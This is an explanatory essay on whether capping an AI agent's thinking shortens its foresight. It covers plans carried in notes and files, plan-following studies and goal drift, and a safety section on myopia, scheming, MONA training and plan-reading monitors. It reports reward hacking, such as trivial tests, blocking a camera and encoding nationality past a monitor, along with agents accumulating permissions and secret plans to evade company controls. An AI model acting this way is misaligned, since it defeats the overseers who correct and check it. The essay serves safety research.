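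Learned knowledge and hidden planning help much less when a plan has many links that are particular to one case. Suppose a company requires nine approvals in a certain order, each with its own conditions, and the agent has just read the rules for the first time. It can't work out which form to file today from general knowledge of offices, and nine links are more than any model in the star-graph tests handled without special training. If the agent can write the plan out, it may need only nine short lines. A severe limit on written reasoning would probably harm plans like this most, even if the whole process took only an afternoon.

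The ceiling also applies only to what the network can work out in one forward pass, not to the whole run. An agent that writes no reasoning still runs a new pass for every token of its commands. After the first approval, only eight links remain, and after the second only seven. The first choice may be the hardest, because the whole chain is still ahead and the agent has written nothing to build on.

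To test whether the ceiling depends on the number of links rather than on time, a researcher could write the same star graph as two office procedures, one with steps that take a minute each and the other with steps that take a month each. If a model with its reasoning turned off fails at the same number of steps in both, its hidden planning is limited by the number of links and can still cover seven months.

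## Plans written into the context and into files

An agent that can work out only a few steps at a time can write them down, read them back on its next turn and continue from there. The argument that caps shorten foresight rests on the premise that nothing carried over from earlier steps adds foresight, which is false in principle for any agent that can keep notes. How much the notes add in practice depends on whether the agent follows them, and agents often depart from their plans, especially long ones.

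### What an agent carries over

A persistent plan is a plan, to-do list or note that stays in the context or in a file, where the agent reads it again at later steps. The agent moving the shop's website could carry a plan over in several ways:

| Carrier | Example | How the agent can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier thoughts in the context | "Copy the images first, because the pages link to them" | The harness removes old thinking |
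| To-do list in the context | Twelve tasks, four of them ticked off | The history outgrows the context window |
| Plan file | A file with every step up to the December sale | The agent never opens the file again |
| Summary made when the context fills up | "Images copied, payment page next" | The summary leaves out part of the plan |
| Notes for a new session | A list of unfinished pages and the next command | The last session stops before writing them |

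According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 or higher keep thinking from earlier turns in the context, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models drop it. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also accept a fixed thinking budget. Because the budget resets with each request, the reasoning that builds up in the context can far exceed it. A model that drops earlier thinking can still carry a plan into later turns by copying it into its ordinary output.

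In a post on building whole applications, Anthropic describes two ways to continue when the context window fills up. With compaction, the same agent continues with a shortened history. With a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a handoff document with the state of the work and the next steps. Resets use extra tokens and time, but Anthropic needed them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the apparent end of its window. Engineers call this "context anxiety", and compaction alone didn't fix it. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets.

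An agent can also get information from the work itself. Even if it starts with no notes, it can see that 140 of the shop's 300 pages are on the new server and that the finished ones run alphabetically from A to K, and it can guess the next job from that.

### The loop as the planner

Let $o_t$ be what the agent observes at step *t*, and let $m_t$ be its memory, meaning everything it carries over from earlier steps. A model call reads both, then produces an action and a new memory:

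$$(a_t, m_{t+1}) = F(o_t, m_t)$$

A cap on thinking limits how much *F* can work out in one call. But $m_t$ comes from the previous call, which read the memory left by the call before it, and so on back to the start. The whole loop therefore acts as the planner, and the action at step 20 can depend on planning spread over 20 calls. If each call adds *N* steps to the same plan and saves the result, *T* calls can work out *N* × *T* steps.

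The premise holds for a plain receding-horizon controller, which has no such memory, and for an agent's first action, which comes before the agent has written anything. To get more foresight than one call provides, the agent has to plan over several calls before it does anything it can't undo. Language-model agents can usually do this easily, because they can use a turn to write a thought or list the files in a folder.

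### Ten subgoals for a 30-step route

Suppose an agent has to reach a station 30 steps away and can take either of two streets at every junction. It can look three steps ahead, which means examining 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions. The station isn't among them, so the search gives it no reason to prefer either street. Searching all 30 steps would mean examining more than two billion positions.

If the agent is given a list of ten subgoals, one for every third step of a good route, it can reach each subgoal in turn with a three-step search. The church is first on the list, the market is second and the station is last. Ten searches, covering 140 positions in all, take the agent to the station, so its reach is now 30 steps even though its lookahead depth is still three.

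How a written list of subgoals affects an agent's effective horizon depends on whether the agent can revise the list. Suppose the agent learns at the start that the bridge at step 28 of its route is closed, and that the only other route starts down a different street. An agent that can revise its subgoals takes that street immediately, so its effective horizon is at least 28 steps. An agent with a fixed list walks 25 steps before its three-step search reaches the bridge.

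The source of the ten subgoals also matters. If a person wrote the list, that person provided the foresight and the agent only worked out the steps between subgoals. If the model wrote it from memory of training text that described the town, the foresight came from learned knowledge.

The agent could also build the list from many short planning calls. If there is only one way back from every junction, it can start at the station, work back three steps, write down the junction it reaches and repeat. Ten of these calls give it the whole list. If there are several ways back, it has to write down more. In a regular grid of streets, routes keep rejoining, so only 1,861 junctions lie within 30 steps of the station. The agent could list them all with their distances by working outwards three steps at a time. If the routes never rejoined, two streets per junction would lead to more than a billion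 different places after 30 steps, far too many to write down. An agent can therefore use memory to combine short searches into a long one only when the results fit in its notes.

### Agents that work in sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a set-up for jobs that take hours or days and don't fit into one context window. It compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), similarly likens every new context window to amnesia.

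In Anthropic's set-up, the first session has its own prompt and only prepares the project. AI Engineer, an engineering conference's website, gives the example of a request to build a copy of the messaging program Slack. The first session turns the request into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which records every change to the code. The feature list also records whether each feature passes its tests. The team stored it as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON files. Every later session starts with an empty context. According to Anthropic, the progress file and the Git history let the new session quickly find out where the work stands. It then makes some progress and updates the notes.

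The feature list serves the same purpose as the ten subgoals. In each session, the agent needs to plan only far enough ahead to finish one feature, even if the whole project takes dozens of sessions. But the user did some of the planning, because this version needed a detailed specification.

Anthropic's later set-up has a planner agent write the specification instead. The planner expanded an engineer's one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. A second agent wrote the code, and a third tested the running program after each round and sent back a list of faults. The agents communicated through files. The engineer had told the planner to avoid technical detail, because an early mistake in the specification could spread through everything built on it.

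Given the same one-sentence request, a single agent produced a game maker in which the characters didn't respond to the controls, while the engineer could play the game in the three-agent version. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much, and its controls probably worked largely because of the testing agent.

A later change gives better evidence of the plan's effect. After moving to Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer simplified the set-up piece by piece. The coding agent could manage without the division into rounds, but without a planner it started building without first writing a specification and produced a program with fewer features. The plan therefore affected what the agent attempted, although this is one engineer's account that doesn't say how many runs it rests on. It also concerns the scope of the work, which isn't quite the same as foresight, since an agent with a short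 feature list might still take account of problems many steps away.

### A million moves

An agent can complete a very long task with almost no memory if someone else supplies the strategy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by listing every move, more than one million in total. Each model call received the current position but not the full history, and produced one move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

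The prompt included instructions for choosing each move. A simple rule is enough when the number of disks is even. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in the order A, B, C and back to A. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A model following this rule needs to know only where the disks are and whether the last move involved the smallest one, so it doesn't have to look ahead.

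Even a tiny error rate would ruin a run this long, so Meyerson and colleagues used voting. The harness samples answers for each move until one has *k* more votes than any other. If a sampled answer is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the winning answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose *p* is 99%. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. By this formula, it is 34% with a lead of three votes and 99% with a lead of four. A lead of four takes about four samples per move. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, and they report that fairly small models without a reasoning mode were good enough.

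*LEAD* (2026) includes a similar method, called atomic decomposition, as one of its baselines for the same puzzle and for one in which two rows of pieces swap places. Each model call again receives only the current position, which prevents old mistakes in the history from causing new ones, but the model also has no record of how the agent got there.

In the Hanoi experiment, the model makes a million moves, but the planning is built into the rule it follows. If the user decided halfway through that the stack should end up on peg B, calls that kept following the rule would still build it on peg C. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that somebody has already divided the task into steps, and leave open how a system could find a good division by itself. The result is strong evidence that a chain of very short-sighted calls can finish a very long task, but no evidence that such a chain can plan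 one.

### Keeping the larger plan in view

ReCAP (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its own plans and keeps putting them back into the context. The model lists all the subtasks it expects and starts on the first one. If a subtask is too large for a single action, the model writes another list for it, and repeats this until it reaches actions it can carry out. When it finishes a subtask, the harness puts the rest of the larger plan back into the context, and the model revises it in light of what has happened.

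Zhang and colleagues compared ReCAP with ReAct on five sets of tasks, including Robotouille, a simulated kitchen in which agents follow recipes, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. They used GPT-4.1 for the software issues and GPT-4o for everything else.

| Tasks | Steps per task | ReAct | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotouille, every action finishes immediately | 10–57 | 38.0% | 70.0% |
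| Robotouille, some actions take time | 21–82 | 24.0% | 53.0% |
| ALFWorld | 4–25 | 84.0% | 91.0% |
| FEVER | 1–10 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5–257 | 39.6% | 44.8% |

ReCAP helped most on the kitchen tasks, which are long and in which one job can block another. In one case, the agent had to cut an onion, but a lettuce was on the cutting board. The ReAct agent got stuck in a loop of picking up the onion and putting it down. The ReCAP agent went back to its larger plan, moved the lettuce to an empty table and continued.

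It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from restoring the plan, because ReCAP also makes more model calls and repeats the rules of the environment every ten calls. On ALFWorld it cost about three times as much as ReAct. Zhang and colleagues tested several reduced versions on one recipe, but none removed only the restored plan. When the harness restored the names of the remaining subtasks without the reasoning behind them, success fell from 80% to 55%. ADaPT, an earlier method that also divides tasks into subtasks but gives each its own context, scored 40% and 14% on the two kinds of kitchen task. Keeping less of the history didn't significantly hurt ReCAP. This finding and both comparisons suggest that the restored text matters.

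The model succeeded on the same recipe 70% of the time when it was limited to five levels of lists, 60% with four, 10% with three and 0% with two. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent with too few levels has to act on subtasks it hasn't broken down far enough. Such a cap would stop an agent from turning its plan into actions, without necessarily shortening the plan.

### What agents do with a plan someone gives them

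In these set-ups, the harness keeps bringing the agent back to its plan. Many other agents have a plan only in their context, and nothing forces them to follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most were on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

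SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a four-part plan. The agent should find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues score how well a run complies with the plan by combining three numbers:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

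The models varied widely in how closely they followed the same plan. Devstral-small nearly always followed the four phases in order, but it also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did little outside the plan but often skipped parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least.

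Liu and colleagues then removed the plan or changed it:

| Change | What the agents did | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept to the same four phases. The DeepSeek models mostly found the code and patched it | Fewer for every model, with the largest loss for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction phase removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs, but less often than with no plan at all | Fewer than with the standard plan, and often fewer than with no plan |
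| Patch before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch | Somewhat fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more. The others complied about as much as before | More for every model |

Without a plan, the agents fell back on habits from training. Devstral-small's habits were almost the same as the plan, so a run that matches the plan doesn't prove that the agent is following it. The plan that left out the reproduction phase gives better evidence. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often with that plan than with no plan, so the text did change their behaviour.

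A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. The DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small did, but their performance fell more when Liu and colleagues removed it. However, each model fixed between 11 and 34 issues only when it didn't have the plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

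These comparisons are rather noisy, since repeated runs with identical settings gave significantly different results. Depending on the model, only 287 to 401 of the 497 issues had the same outcome in all three runs. The main patterns remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at those issues. DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls on 349 issues when the plan lacked the reproduction phase, so its poor results there are not purely a planning failure.

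### What agents do with their own plans

A general recipe for fixing bugs isn't much of a long-range plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B carried out the plans they wrote for each task. The tasks were household tasks, software issues and two sets of web tasks. An agent counted as keeping to its plan if it carried out all the steps in order, with any number of other actions in between.

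When the plan was part of their context, ReAct agents followed it in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and the web test Mind2Web, depending on the model and the test. Oota and colleagues give this range as 22% to 45%, but Gemma followed its plan in only 12.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, another web test, agents followed their plans in 42% to 68% of runs.

Agents kept to longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Some of this decline comes from the measure, which counts a single missing step as a failure, so longer plans have more chances to fail. If an agent keeps to 40% of its plans of four or five steps and every step is equally likely to be followed, it should still keep to about 16% of nine-step plans. The actual figure was close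 to zero, so agents do seem to depart from longer plans more readily than the measure alone would explain.

The check is crude. When two people judged 100 runs, their agreement with the program was low, with kappa values of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.35. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake, since an agent that discovers something new should sometimes change course.

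Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that enforce the plan. In the hierarchical version, one component divides the task into subgoals and passes them to workers in the planned order. The table compares it with an agent that has no written plan and one that only has the plan in its context:

| Test and model | No plan | Plan in the context | Plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% |
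| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 71.4% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 60.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

Adding a plan to the context made little difference, but enforcing one helped a lot. The enforced version also organises the work differently, so the gain may not come entirely from following the plan. In another version, where the harness enforced a complete plan that the agent couldn't revise, DeepSeek scored only 55.6% on ALFWorld. A judge model's ratings of plan quality had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded.

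So for these models, a written plan alone adds less foresight than the memory argument allows. But the models are all fairly small, and a stronger one may follow its plans more reliably.

### Holding a goal for 100,000 tokens

The text an agent carries over can also make it drift from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this with a simulated investment fund and four models from 2024. The instructions told the agent that its overall goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but that it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice when this happened, return to the emissions goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

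The profit phase lasted between two and 64 rounds, and by its end the longest runs contained about 91,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues measured how far the agent's later investments fell short of those it made when it pursued the emissions goal from the start. If the agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in that comparison run but only 60% after the profit phase, the drift was 0.2. A separate score measured its failure to sell the old stocks.

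All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some longer than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues call its adherence nearly perfect, but its score for failing to sell was 0.72 out of 1 in the hardest setting, which included emails and news stories urging it to pursue profits.

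The emissions goal was in the context the whole time, so losing the text can't explain the drift. The goal's distance from the current step doesn't explain much of it either, because most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same total length. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless sentences, models were more likely to continue in the same way the more of these sentences there were. Arike and colleagues suggest that models tend to imitate their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models made more errors after a history full of errors.

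Two other experiments come close to deleting or swapping a plan midway. In one, Arike and colleagues emptied the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the instructions and the portfolio, and drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. In the other, they gave GPT-4o mini a history that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and vice versa. GPT-4o mini then drifted less than with its own history, and Claude bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time. These differences were mostly not significant either, but they suggest that the history can improve or worsen later choices.

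### Deleting or swapping the plan

Removing a whole history removes facts, habits and plans together. To find out what the plan contributes, a researcher could pause an agent halfway through a task, make several copies of it and change only the plan:

| Change to the plan | If the plan guides the agent | If the agent would do the same anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same content | No change | No change |
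| Deleted, with the facts kept | Later actions change | No change |
| Swapped for an equally good plan | The agent follows the new plan | The agent continues on its old course |

The researcher would have to remove every trace of the old plan, including thoughts, summaries and files that repeat it. The researcher should also pause the agent when its finished work fits both plans, or the agent could reconstruct the old plan from that work. The reworded copy shows how much the agent's actions vary when the content of the plan stays the same.

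This test shows whether a plan influences behaviour, but not whether it adds foresight. To test foresight, the researcher also has to change a distant consequence. Suppose the agent moving the website plans to copy all the pages and then point the shop's web address at the new server on 20 November. Halfway through, it learns that the company managing the address will make no changes between 15 November and January. It should now deal with the address first. A copy of the agent without the plan receives the same news and facts, but has to work out for itself that the freeze matters.

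Let *a* be the action of dealing with the address first, *P* the plan and ∅ its absence. The foresight that the plan adds is

$$\big[\pi(a \mid P, \text{news}) - \pi(a \mid P, \text{no news})\big] - \big[\pi(a \mid \varnothing, \text{news}) - \pi(a \mid \varnothing, \text{no news})\big]$$

where π is the share of runs in which the agent takes the action. If the news raises this share from 10% to 80% with the plan, but only from 10% to 30% without it, the plan adds 50 percentage points. If the two increases are equal, the plan adds nothing at that distance, even if the agent ticks off every item on it.

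None of the experiments on plans varied a distant consequence in this way. Liu and colleagues changed the plan before the run started, and Anthropic's engineer removed the planner. A researcher could also repeat the test with the plan restated just before the news arrives. If the plan helps only when it appears recently in the context, reminders every few steps might restore the model's foresight. If restating the plan doesn't help, the model is either ignoring it or failing to connect it with the news.

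## Whether capped planning makes an agent safer

Safety researchers worry that an agent might behave well for months only because good behaviour will later bring it more access or less supervision. If a cap stopped the agent from looking months ahead, it might remove this danger cheaply. The argument is:

1. A harmful long-term strategy requires the agent to weigh distant consequences.
2. A capped agent can't weigh distant consequences.
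3. Therefore, a capped agent won't pursue harmful long-term strategies.

A capped agent can still weigh some distant consequences by using learned knowledge, hidden planning and notes. But a cap might reduce how much those consequences influence the agent, and a developer could accept that weaker effect. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on what the agent is trying to achieve and on how much foresight a harmful strategy needs.

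### The button

A myopic agent that counts nothing beyond the current task gains nothing by collecting money, permissions or trust for the next one.

The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of +1 in the current episode, or round of the task, and −10 in the next. A far-sighted agent leaves the button alone, while a myopic agent presses it. The researchers want the agent to press it, even though doing so lowers its total reward. Leaving the button alone stands in for deception, because an agent that deceives its developers also gives up a reward now to get a larger one later.

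Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might not press the button. Suppose identical agents face it in successive episodes. If they all press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if they all refrain. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way may conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too. Refraining then looks 9 points better within the current episode. This reasoning, called superrationality, lets agents cooperate across episodes even though none of them cares about future ones.

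Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. In another version, every agent after step 1,000 loses a reward of 10 if the button is pressed. An agent that doesn't know what step it is on, and thinks it is past step 1,000 with probability *p*, expects a reward of 1 − 10*p* from pressing. It leaves the button alone if *p* is above 10%.

A commenter on the essay replies that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards individual actions, so it should teach reward-seeking agents to press if their training includes situations like this one. That seems right for agents that learn from many such rounds, but it is less reassuring about a model that meets the situation for the first time and decides to cooperate by reasoning about it.

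The essay also points out that myopia is compatible with almost any goal. An agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button", and any series of actions fits some short-term goal. The essay describes the extreme cases as unlikely in practice, but myopia alone doesn't show that an agent is safe.

A cap on thinking doesn't make an agent myopic in this sense. With a few dozen tokens, an agent that cares about the next episode can work out that gaining 1 now doesn't make up for losing 10 later, and decide not to press the button.

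### A cap leaves the goal unchanged

The main objection to the safety argument is that a cap limits computation and not the objective horizon, which comes from training and instructions. An agent that cares about next year and can compute only three steps will take the three steps that look best for next year. In the notation of receding-horizon control, with rewards in place of costs, it chooses the actions that give the highest value of

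$$r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + V(s_3)$$

Here $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards on the next three steps, $s_3$ is the situation after them, and *V* is the agent's estimate of how good that situation is for the rest of the year. The cap sets the number of steps but does not change *V*, and a tighter cap makes the choice depend more on *V*.

A chess program that looks three moves ahead will rarely give away its queen, even when it has found no use for the queen in those moves, because its scoring formula counts a queen as worth about nine pawns. Like a queen, money, account permissions and the trust of the people in charge help with many different goals, and a model can learn this from its training text. An agent with a long-term goal could therefore accumulate permissions without having worked out how it will use them.

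Replanning doesn't weaken the goal either. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that success at long tasks depends on returning to the same target after every obstacle. An agent that changed targets each time wouldn't reliably reach its original one. If a capped agent finishes a 200-step job despite many surprises, something must keep directing it towards the same goal, usually the task in its prompt. A harmful goal that was equally stable would survive replanning just as well.

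An agent can cause some kinds of harm without a long plan. For example, an agent that never intended to take over a shop's payment account may discover, while repairing a script, that it has full access. If taking over the account would now serve its goal and requires only one command, a three-step limit wouldn't prevent it.

Steps that are acceptable one by one can also add up to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns of this in describing the company's experience with an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to cut her hosting bill. It moves old backups to cheaper storage, then shortens how long they are kept, then makes new backups less often. Each change saves money and looks reasonable, but together they could leave the shop without a usable copy of its orders,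 although the agent never planned this.

In this case, short foresight is part of the problem, because an agent that looked further ahead might have noticed the combined effect of the changes. A person who approves one command at a time could miss it too. OpenAI responded to its experience by adding a monitor that reads the whole series of actions and can pause the run for the user to inspect. A step cap can help in a similar way if someone reviews the work whenever the cap stops it, but the benefit comes from the review, since the cap doesn't change the agent's goal.

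Developers also want their models to care about some distant outcomes. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the example of a user who asks for help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade. The developer still wants the model to refuse. Similarly, an agent doing a short job shouldn't poison the next century's drinking water. Giving no weight to distant consequences would remove an agent's reason to avoid long-term damage as well as its reason to seek long-term power.

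### Shortening the horizon in training

If the goal is the problem, a developer could try to shorten the horizon over which training rewards the agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed such a method, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that the developer wouldn't want, at least two of which are necessary to earn it.

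Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to maximise the current reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA adjusts it to maximise only

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where *s* is the current situation and *a* the action. The immediate reward is $r^I$. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on, made without seeing what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues separate the two because an agent that optimises over one step would otherwise have little reason to do anything useful for the future. With approval, it can learn long-term behaviour, but only the kind whose value the overseer can foresee.

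Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point if they are correct. The agent's program then passes all the easy tests, earning 1 more point, but only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary training counts both steps, so easy tests total 2 points and thorough tests 1.6, and the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 1 point at the first step, and the later score doesn't count towards the choice of tests. If the overseer also gives 0.1 points of approval for thoroughness, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

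Farquhar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that is now several generations old. The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the solution. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both agents received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

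In a second experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The agent with ordinary training avoided the penalty but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

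The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. With accurate approval, agents trained over one step did the task properly, while agents trained over long horizons blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

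The longer-horizon version of MONA looks a lot like receding-horizon control. Training adds up the immediate rewards over a fixed window of steps, then adds the overseer's approval at the end of the window. The approval serves as the terminal cost, so the overseer estimates the value of everything that comes later. When planning is capped while an agent is in use, the agent has to make that estimate itself.

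The approval loses its value if it depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model decide on each loan from the agent's summary, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent still optimised over one step, but it again learned to pass on nationality in its summaries, because the reward for the later decision was now part of the reward for the summary.

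MONA can't prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. It also gives the agent a reason to mislead whoever provides the approval. It removes an incentive to make long-term plans but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't make them, since a model may have picked up a long-term goal from other parts of its training. Two of the experiments lasted only two steps and the third took place in a toy world, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

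MONA can also limit an agent's ability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in one of the games between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake until it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. They don't recommend the method for today's models, both because of this limit and because reward hacking in current systems is still fairly easy to notice. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may not understand.

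### Long plans from short-term goals

MONA training shortens the horizon of an agent's rewards but doesn't limit how long the agent can reason once deployed. Carlsmith argues that this combination could be very useful. Much of the research needed to make AI safe consists of tasks that people can check fairly soon, such as finding bugs in code, running short experiments and drafting papers under supervision. He doesn't think an AI needs long-term goals for any of these.

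Carlsmith extends the argument to plans that people couldn't make themselves. Suppose you want to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but don't know how. You ask an AI that cares only about the reward you give for its next suggestion. If you can recognise a good suggestion, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to suggest steps that really move you towards the billion. The plan covers more than a year, even though the AI cares only about your next rating. If the AI can fool you, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is bad, though better than plans designed to take power.

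This agent is almost the opposite of a capped agent with a long-term goal:

| | Works out few steps | Works out many steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares about the next reward** | A button-presser that acts on impulse | Carlsmith's billion-dollar adviser |
| **Cares about next year** | A capped agent that takes the best three steps towards next year | A long-term planner without a cap |

A cap moves an agent from the right-hand column to the left. It can't move an agent into the top row, which is the position the argument for myopia mainly supports.

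Carlsmith lists four reasons to doubt short-term goals. The tasks that matter most may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. Companies may find it more profitable to train for long-term goals directly. He thinks these are all fair concerns but still considers short-term systems quite a bit safer.

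The worry about conversion applies even more strongly to caps, because a developer can remove a cap by changing one setting. To turn the billion-dollar adviser into a long-term agent, a developer has to build a loop around it that carries out its suggestions, and perhaps train it further.

### What a cap makes harder

The strongest argument for caps is that they impair plans the model hasn't seen before the most. In the chess experiments by Pleiss and colleagues, limiting GPT-5's reasoning hurt its play far more in random positions than in familiar ones. A plan to get around a particular company's controls would probably depend on details of that company, like the nine approvals in an unfamiliar office, so the agent couldn't simply recall it. A cap might therefore interfere with such a plan more than with routine work.

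A cap could also make a secret plan much less likely to succeed, even if it only modestly lowers the agent's accuracy. A plan that has to stay hidden from watchful people may fail at the first mistake, provided that mistakes do expose it. If such a plan has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 82% of cases. At 90% per step, it succeeds in only 12%. An ordinary job with the same error rate would suffer much less, because the agent can try again after a failed test.

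This protection can block useful plans, because some of those are also unfamiliar. It is weaker if the agent can continue planning on the next turn. A developer who relies on a thinking budget for safety would have to control what the agent carries over, for example by clearing its earlier reasoning and checking its notes.

### Plans that people can read

If an agent has to write down a long plan, an overseer can read it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a version of this argument when GPT-4 was the leading model. They describe language agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in files. In one of their examples, a simulated town called Smallville, each resident is an agent. A program stores what the resident observes, and a language model turns the most important memories into a plan for the next day. Anyone who opens the file for a resident named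 Sam Moore can see that he wants to run in a local election and how he intends to win votes.

They also consider a language model that has secretly developed its own goals. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so they argue that it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where the information would not be secret. They suggest having a weaker model grade every plan for danger and stopping the agent if a plan fails this check.

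Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect this to make a large difference. Carlsmith had estimated a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of a very advanced AI, and they show how language agents might lower that to 0.05%, or to 1.9% with more cautious assumptions. The lower figures are only illustrative, because they come from multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities by reductions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose themselves.

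Their argument has a gap, because a model with the same weights and similar instructions may reach the same conclusion every time it runs. If it has a hidden goal, it could form the same intention in each session without storing anything. This would work well for a simple policy, such as always preferring the option that gives it more access, but not for a complicated plan with many details.

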